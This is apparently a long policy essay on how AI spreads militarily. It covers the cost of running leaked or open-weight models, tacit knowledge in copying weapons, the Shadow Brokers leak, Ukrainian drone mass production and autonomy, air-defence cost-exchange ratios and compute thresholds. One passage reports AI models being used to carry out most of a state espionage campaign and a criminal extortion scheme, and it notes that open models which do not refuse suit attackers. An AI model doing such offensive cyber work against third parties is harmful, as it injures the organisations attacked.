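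A copier that runs the model itself pays for chips instead of tokens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights and uses roughly 50 billion of them for each token. Each weight used takes about two operations per token, so 1,000 agents need 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. About five H100 chips could do this at their peak speed, but generating text usually leaves most of that speed unused. Assuming each chip achieves 5 percent of its peak, it can support about ten agents, so 1,000 agents need about 100 chips. At the early 2024 rental price used earlier, those chips would cost about $13,000 a day, not far below Mistral's price.

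| Agents | Tokens a day | Cost a day at Mistral's list price | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.32 billion | $18,000 | About 100 |
| 100,000 | 432 billion | $1.8 million | About 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.32 trillion | $18 million | About 100,000 |

Chips therefore still limit what a copier can do with leaked weights, but the limit is high. A thousand agents would take more than a century to use as many chip-hours as the frontier training run described earlier. The 750 or so H100s that the American remote-access rule lets Chinese companies rent could run about 7,500 agents. UK AISI calculated that one attempt at a long simulated network attack with DeepSeek's model costs $1.19, so $18,000 would pay for about 15,000 attempts. The cost of inference hardly restrains a group that wants to break into a few networks, but it does limit an army that wants a million agents at work during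 a war, especially if the army rents its chips and the owner can cut it off.

A copier also has to pay for at least enough chips to hold the whole model, even to run a single agent. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 35 H100s. But GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, would fit on four and scores almost as well on a general index of ability (42 to Kimi K3's 44).

The example leaves out the tokens that agents read, which may cost more than the tokens they write. Mistral charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for an earlier version of Large. At those prices, if an agent read twenty tokens for each one it wrote, the reading would cost $10 for every $1.50 of writing. Discounts of up to 90 percent on repeated text could cut the $10 to about $1.

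Large 4's list price per token is well above its predecessor's, so token prices do not always fall. The price of a completed task is more informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Large 4 costs $1.13 for each task in the general index, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro costs $0.13 and scores higher. A budget of $18,000 would therefore pay for about 16,000 tasks with Large 4 or 138,000 with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Sellers may charge less than their costs to win customers, and these are not military tasks. Still, $18,000 is not a reliable floor when the price per task differs ninefold between two models on sale in the same month.

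Cheaper inference lets a copier with little money do more, but it does the same for everyone else. A state with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run a hundred times as many agents, whatever inference costs. A fall in price matters most for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as attacking a network that nobody defends. It matters much less when one side's agents search for flaws that the other side's agents are trying to fix. Similarly, in the contest model, lowering the unit cost for both sides leaves their shares unchanged.

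### Copies get old

A copied model stays as it was when it was copied, while its developer keeps building better ones. Suppose two rivals have equal numbers of chips, and the developer's new models double the effectiveness of each of its agents every year. In the contest model, a copier that never updates its copy has half the prize at the start, a third after one year, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. The rate of improvement is invented, but the copier's share would decline in a similar way at any steady rate.

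To keep up, the copier has to copy newer models, so the cost recurs. If a theft costs $10 million and the stolen model is useful for two years, the copier spends $5 million a year. If progress speeds up and the model is useful for only six months, the same theft costs $20 million a year, and the developer may have improved its security before the next attempt. An army that relies on foreign open-weight models avoids this expense, but it can't control whether developers release the next one.

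Old copies also become expensive to run compared with newer models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has about a third as many weights as its V4 Pro. According to Tom's Hardware, it scores 39 on the index, compared with 36 for V4 Pro, and costs $0.27 a task, compared with $0.67. An actor with only V4 Pro would pay more than twice as much for slightly worse work.

Owners can slow this ageing by adapting the weights or giving the model better software to work with. They also have an advantage over customers of the newest closed models, because those models refuse some requests. In one cybersecurity test, Large 4 scored 82 percent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 79 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 percent. Both American models declined some of the tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability. An outsider planning an attack would find a weaker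 model more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help. Ageing is a greater handicap against a government that can use a frontier model without such restrictions.

### Knowledge that is not in the file

Some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon has never been written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two University of Edinburgh sociologists who distinguish this tacit knowledge, which perhaps nobody could write down, from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to argue that designing one depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though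 qualified sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them to some extent. According to The Independent's account of this argument, even an experienced scientist may need face-to-face teaching or a long period of trial and error to learn some procedures.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists tested a copy four years later, in August 1949, while Los Alamos had taken a little over two years from its opening to the first test. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, which accounts for much of the delay.

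Fogbank is a clearer case because the United States lacked only the people who knew how to make it. Fogbank is the code name of a material the country made in the 1980s for Trident missile warheads. When it began refurbishing the warheads in the 1990s, it could not make more because those staff had retired or moved on and left no adequate records. According to The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), recovering the process took $69 million and more than a decade. The sum was trivial for the American nuclear programme, but the delay was significant. Money cannot easily shorten this kind of learning, which is why Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls tacit knowledge a less apparent component of a weapons programme.

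Gilli and Gilli extend the argument to complex conventional weapons. They write that imitation is cheaper than invention if a copier can easily acquire the industry needed to use foreign designs and if the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held in the early twentieth century. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-built warships. Japan bought foreign examples, tested and improved them, and by 1913 had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Weapons have since become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with the others, so a copier has to learn how to make the parts and how they work together.

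Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, that political scientists most often objected that a state with enough determination would find a way. He answered that determination doesn't shorten the learning. China had worked on engines for advanced fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its best engine still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines in its J-20 stealth fighter, so the difficulty of learning gave the United States a long delay rather than permanent protection.

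Some of their other examples are weaker. In their Washington Post article, Gilli and Gilli say that the Soviet Union obtained blueprints of the Concorde airliner but couldn't get far with them. But the Soviet equivalent, the Tu-144, flew two months before Concorde did, although it carried passengers for only seven months. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) makes the broader criticism that much of the proliferation governments worry about involves simpler weapons, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrial countries can make. Gilli and Gilli also told Gady that fears of drone proliferation had been exaggerated, a view that the war in Ukraine has made hard to defend.

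Their argument applies only partly to AI. Model weights are the finished model rather than a blueprint for it, so a copy can't be spoiled by a manufacturing flaw such as an impurity in a casting. A thief can run a stolen model without knowing how the developer trained it, but would need that knowledge to build its successor. An army also still has to make the parts work together when it connects the model to its own radars, radios and missiles. Andrea Gilli made a similar point about 3D printing. He said that printing may turn some manufacturing skill into a file, but an American component could still cause unexpected problems in a Chinese aircraft full of Chinese parts.

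### The lesson of electricity

Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, thought that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe disagree in *Engines of power*. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and achieve their full effect only after other technologies change around them. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military benefits to come slowly, through many separate applications and more productive factories. In their account, armed forces gain most if they can draw on engineers, suppliers and infrastructure from a strong civilian industry. By this reasoning, downloading one model would not give an army the full military benefits of AI.

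Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia was ahead in a few applications. Japan sent a delegation to study Russia's electric mines in 1877, and Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported critical components, such as high-voltage transformers, until the war cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans, who had access to detailed Russian marching orders, took 100,000 prisoners.

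Ding and Dafoe used submarines to test whether Russia lagged in electrification simply because it was poor and badly organised. Submarines had few civilian uses and needed a much narrower set of skills, and here Russia came closer to Britain. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there. This suggests that poverty and poor organisation do not explain the whole gap in electrification.

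Even the armed forces of advanced countries adopted electricity slowly. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The US Army had trouble keeping its electricians, since it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when civilians with similar skills earned about $100. Armed forces that want AI engineers also have to compete with higher civilian pay.

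Ding and Dafoe acknowledge relying on a single case, and the Russian defeat at Tannenberg had other causes, including poor coordination between the two armies. Electricity also needed wires, motors and redesigned factories, while a model can be sent over an existing network and run on computers that an army already owns. Ding and Dafoe think a substantial military effect will take longer than the ten to twenty years that some forecast. That may well be right for logistics and weapons production, which involve large organisations and physical equipment, but it is much less convincing for cyber operations, where both the weapon and its target are software.

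### What happened when hacking tools leaked

Malware is the closest precedent for a weapon that anyone can copy. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. On 14 April 2017 it released more of them, including one for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw that tool exploited a month before.

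Two other states used the tool within eleven weeks of its release. Four weeks after the release, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

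Cheap copying led to rapid reuse and enormous damage, but it was much less effective at getting the copiers what they wanted. A British researcher found a way to halt WannaCry within hours, and the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms. NotPetya's makers did not control where it spread, and it hit companies in Russia too.

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber operations, argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons are more transitory than conventional weapons, because they can lose their effect once defenders learn about the flaw they exploit and fix it. How quickly this happens depends on the weapon, the attacker and the defender. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), he argues that a state needs skilled people, knowledge of flaws, tools, infrastructure and a working organisation, and that people matter most. The people needed include analysts, testers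 and lawyers as well as programmers. A leaked tool meets only some of these needs. The Russian team behind NotPetya, for example, reached its victims by first breaking into the company that made a popular Ukrainian accounting program.

The evidence on how quickly such weapons expire is mixed. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 tools that exploited secret flaws and found that the flaws stayed secret for almost seven years on average. Even after a flaw becomes public, a tool is useful to a copier as long as some of the copier's targets have not installed the fix. When WannaCry struck, its victims had had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix.

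A trained model would probably stay useful longer than a single hacking tool. Fixing a flaw disables the tools that depend on it, while a model good at finding flaws can look for another. Defenders can run the same search, however, and those with newer models and more chips will find many of the flaws first.

### Whether AI can supply the expertise

The strongest reason to doubt that skill will keep limiting copiers is that a capable model may provide it. A copier that lacks experienced hackers or engineers could use the model it has just copied for help.

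Some evidence from 2025 supports this. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains questions about practical laboratory problems that textbooks rarely cover. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent of them correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

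The same campaign also showed the limits of this help. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work. Human operators chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and made the main decisions. AI replaced much of the labour of a skilled organisation, but the attackers still needed the organisation. Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and the company has an interest in how people see its model's abilities and its own vigilance.

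A trial published in 2026 tests the role of tacit knowledge more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Good answers to written questions about laboratory work evidently did not amount to the ability to do it. The models were from mid-2025, though, and newer ones may help more.

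Results for open models in 2026 are uneven. On the three cybersecurity tests that Tom's Hardware reports, Large 4 scored 82, 51 and 16 percent. An expert can work around such gaps, but a novice may not notice them.

AI will probably reduce the need for expertise soonest where mistakes cost little and show up quickly. An AI agent can try an attack on a copy of a network, see within seconds that it has failed and try again thousands of times, learning by trial and error some of what an experienced hacker knows. But an engineer who follows a model's advice on a turbine blade has to cast the blade, build the engine and run it to find out whether the advice was good, and each test takes a factory, materials and time.

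## Autonomous weapons built from cheap parts

A small propeller-driven drone needs neither a turbine blade nor a frontier AI model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons built from ordinary parts would spread as rifles had. The letter, which more than 34,000 people have signed, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but excludes cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions.

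The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years, and that an arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with them. Because the weapons need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", the signatories expected that every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They predicted that the weapons would eventually appear on the black market and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They therefore called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

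The war in Ukraine has tested much of this argument, but mostly with remotely piloted drones, so it provides good evidence about whether states can mass-produce cheap flying weapons but weaker evidence about autonomy.

### Millions of drones

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter whose pilot watches through its camera and flies it into the target. Just Security gives its price as $300 to $400, and puts Ukrainian output at 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts output of military drones of all kinds at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. More than 160 companies make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

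Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary. In April the defence ministry planned for more than 7 million drones (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). By July President Zelensky was claiming 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*), while TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* puts the likely total at 5 or 6 million. In October the ministry said that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times on the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That rise fits the higher figures better, although part of it may come from the ministry's agency taking over purchases that others used to make.

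Russian output is harder to establish. TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, less than half of Ukraine's total for 2025. But StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukraine uses only 30 percent more drones than Russia. The two figures may count different things, or the estimate of Russian output may be too low.

Mass production has therefore happened at low cost. At $400 each, 3 million FPV drones cost $1.2 billion, close to what Pakistan spent in a year on its nuclear establishment. Ukraine's security council says the country turned to FPV drones in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, which is not the cause the signatories expected. The council now attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a higher figure from a former defence minister, who was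 counting strikes by all drones. Both figures come from a government that is promoting its drone industry.

### How many choose their own targets

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. These figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS based on interviews with officers and manufacturers. In most of these drones, the AI handles only the end of the flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, and software then tracks it through the camera and steers, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik drone similarly. These drones fall outside the 2015 definition because a person has chosen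 the target.

Adding a guidance module to a drone costs little. The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs between $50 and $100, according to RBC-Ukraine. A complete drone with the module sells for $448, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade in which The Fourth Law's modules raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent.

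At $400 a drone and a 20 percent hit rate, a hit takes five drones and costs $2,000. If the module raised the hit rate to 80 percent, each drone would cost $448 and a hit would cost $560. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to just 22.4 percent. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data, and the company's claims range from two to five times as many successes. Even a doubling would cut the cost of a hit to $1,120.

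Not every drone has a module despite these savings, partly because there are other ways around jamming. According to StrategyPage, 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so a human pilot stays in charge and there is no radio signal to jam. Autonomy is also much harder to achieve beyond the last stretch of the flight. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) found in March that a human was still involved in most military uses of AI.

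Russia builds its own versions of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, under the name Geran, and some now seem to search for targets on their own. In December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said that jamming over Kyiv blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were relying mainly on autonomous guidance (UA.News, *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system*). He explained that some look for a target until they run out of fuel, while others may strike without properly identifying anything (Adevărul, *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*). Jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

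The 2015 definition covers a drone that searches for a target and attacks it, but not one that gets lost and hits whatever is below, though the two can be hard to tell apart from the ground. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, says that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They don't do it well. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quoted in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. An army that doesn't mind hitting the wrong building can start using autonomous weapons sooner than one that does, even if both pay the same for parts.

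### Parts that come from one country

An FPV drone needs motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards. These parts are cheap, but many come from China. The motors contain strong permanent magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. China began to restrict exports of some drones and drone parts in 2023, and of some rare-earth magnets in 2025. CSIS lists a Chinese ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine among the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian industry. The signatories were right that the materials are not costly, but materials can be hard to obtain when one country dominates the supply and can refuse to sell them.

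So far these limits have not stopped mass production. Ukraine's output nearly doubled in 2025 while they were in force, though output alone cannot show how many more drones Ukraine would have built without the restrictions, or how much less it would have paid. Ukraine's security council says the country now makes components at home, and Kryzhanivska reports that a South Korean company has developed battery packs for Ukrainian interceptor drones. But a motor assembled in Ukraine may still contain a Chinese magnet.

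Russia has had no trouble finding parts either. Adevărul, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports that the Geran-5, a drone Russia first used in January 2026, has a Chinese jet engine, an onboard computer based on the Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) and electronics from China, Germany and the United States. Export controls work badly on goods like these because so many people buy them for other reasons. A weapons maker is much harder to spot among the millions of people who buy hobby computers than among the few customers for centrifuges.

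Training data may be scarcer than any of the parts. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, many from the battlefield, and have to keep updating them as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A newcomer can buy the same camera but not the same footage, which may be why Britain has signed a battlefield data deal with Ukraine. The finished software is also harder to copy than the drone itself. CSIS found that an enemy could replicate drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption significantly slowed attempts to copy the AI. With open-weight models, by contrast, the file is easier to copy than the hardware.

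### Armed groups

In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Tom Simpson, a philosopher and former Royal Marine, doubted that cheapness alone explains how weapons reach insurgents. He pointed out that small wars are full of Kalashnikovs rather than American M16s largely because the Soviet Union armed its favoured insurgents, and its collapse put more of the rifles into circulation. He also thought a ban would not hold for weapons that people can build in a basement, but might hold for expensive ones, which involve few actors and require factories and tests that outsiders can see.

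Remotely piloted drones have reached armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, but the growth in attacks came before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the spread to date has been of human skill, not knowledge of AI.

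This supports what the signatories said about cheap drones, but their prediction about autonomous ones remains unconfirmed. A cartel that attacks villages or rival gangs rarely faces jamming, so it has little reason to pay even $50 for a guidance module. It might want one if police began to jam its drones. Autonomy would also help a group with few pilots, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

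Leakage from Ukraine could matter more after the war. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the country's first export licence for finished combat drones, issued in July 2026, was for the US Army. That sale is very unlikely to supply the black market, but if Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and one in a thousand goes missing, it would lose 10,000 drones a year, many times the number of attacks the cartels have carried out.

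### What it costs to stop one

Cheap drones create a problem for a defender with expensive missiles. Most public estimates of a Shahed drone's price fall between $20,000 and $50,000. A PAC-3 MSE, the most modern missile for the American Patriot air-defence system, costs about $4 million. If one missile stops one drone, and the drone costs $35,000 (the midpoint of that range), the cost-exchange ratio (the attacker's cost divided by the defender's) is about 0.009, which means the defender pays about 114 times as much as the attacker.

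The United States and its Gulf partners faced this problem in the 2026 conflict with Iran, which designed the Shahed. At these prices, a thousand drones cost $35 million and a thousand Patriot missiles $4 billion. Rich states could afford that many missiles once but could not easily replace them, because the manufacturer was making only about 600 a year in 2025. Defenders therefore try to stop drones with fighter aircraft, guns and jammers, and to save Patriots for the ballistic missiles that little else can stop.

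Ukraine's answer has been to send up drones against drones. Its interceptor drones cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000 each. If one costs $3,000 and has a probability p of bringing down a Shahed, the defender needs 1/p of them on average, and the ratio is

35,000 ÷ (3,000/p) ≈ 11.7p.

The defender comes out ahead whenever p is above about 9 percent. The table also includes an automatic gun turret, because a Ukrainian soldier quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* said about 50 rounds had been enough to shoot down one Geran. The $5 price per round is an assumption.

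| Defence against a $35,000 drone | Cost per drone stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile | $4 million | 0.009 |
| Interceptor drones, one in ten succeeds | $30,000 | 1.2 |
| Interceptor drones, half succeed | $6,000 | 5.8 |
| Gun turret, 50 rounds | $250 | 140 |

These figures cover only ammunition. A turret protects a small area, so a country needs many, and interceptor drones need radars and trained crews. Still, the gap between the first row and the others is so wide that adding the cost of turrets, radars and crews would probably not close it.

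The attacker can respond by building faster drones. The Geran-5 cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour, too fast for most propeller-driven interceptors, and Beskrestnov considers it closer to a missile than a drone. Of the 96 attack drones that Russia launched on 28 August 2026, 70 percent had jet engines, according to Kryzhanivska. A jet engine makes the drone more expensive, but if the defender has to go back to using Patriots, the attacker could spend up to $4 million per drone without spending more than the defender. Ukraine also has to import effective missiles against Shaheds. Gun turrets have shot down some Geran-5s, so the defender may not always need a missile.

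Even cheap interceptors leave the defender at a cost disadvantage against the cheapest drones. A $3,000 interceptor that never missed would still cost 7.5 times as much as the $400 FPV drone it destroyed.

An attacker can also make use of drones that don't get through. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimates that only 5 to 9 percent of Ukraine's long-range weapons penetrate Russian defences, according to *Only 5-9% of Ukraine’s long-range strikes penetrate Russian air defences* (2026). Ukraine sends inexpensive drones first, to use up Russian ammunition and reveal Russian radars, and then sends missiles and heavier drones through the gaps. If every weapon cost $35,000, Ukraine would spend $390,000 to $700,000 for each one that got through. That is still far less than the cost of a Patriot missile, and a refinery is worth much more than either.

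### Small models and compute thresholds

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, January 2026) argues that American policy has concentrated on the wrong kind of AI. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Gupta and Reddie say that the most consequential military uses are narrow ones, such as recognising targets and combining sensor data, because these let inexpensive weapons destroy expensive ones.

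The main example is Ukraine, which runs models with millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, and the hardware has about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

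Thresholds based on compute are not a practical way to catch such models. Training one for a week on a single H100, at the speed assumed earlier for a frontier run, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order. A threshold low enough to include this model would also include a huge amount of ordinary research.

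Gupta and Reddie also think thresholds are politically weak. In January 2025 the United States announced broad controls on chips and model weights, and within four months it said it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that the controls were easy to rescind because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent. They would define weaponisation by what a system can do and what its users intend, then test for it. A test of target recognition, for example, would measure how accurate a model remained when its sensors were degraded or the enemy was jamming it. They would then base chip thresholds on the results.

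Their diagnosis is persuasive for drones, but the remedy is hard to apply to them. Even if a test proved that a small model was an excellent weapon, the government would still have to find an input it could control. The chips are in ordinary commercial products, CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software, and the training takes little computing power. Battlefield data may be the only input a government could realistically withhold.

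Another of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, fits the argument less well. Chinese companies trained these large language models on chips that complied with export controls. This may show that the chip controls have gaps, but it doesn't show that small models matter more.

A model that recognises tanks slightly better may not justify putting a bigger chip in a drone. A better model is worth much more in cyber operations, as Kimi K3's failure in the browser tests showed. Gupta and Reddie accept part of this. They list AI agents that find and exploit software flaws among the dangers, and say they do not claim that compute is irrelevant. Restricting advanced chips may therefore slow a rival's cyber programme while doing almost nothing about its drones, and restricting motors and magnets would do the opposite.

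It is less clear whether armies need frontier AI models to plan how they use cheap drones. KSE Institute recommends that Ukraine's industry prioritise systems, some built on language models, that combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages to help commanders make decisions. Ukraine's defence ministry is testing one called SPECTR, which anticipates Russian actions and suggests options. A senior Ukrainian air-defence officer suspects that Russia also uses AI to plan its raids, because drones arrive over Odesa in closely spaced waves that would be difficult to coordinate by hand, but he says the extent of Russian use is hard to judge. If planning on this scale needs a frontier model, compute will affect how well an army uses its drones, though not how many it can build. But an army could download an open-weight model if one is good enough for the task.
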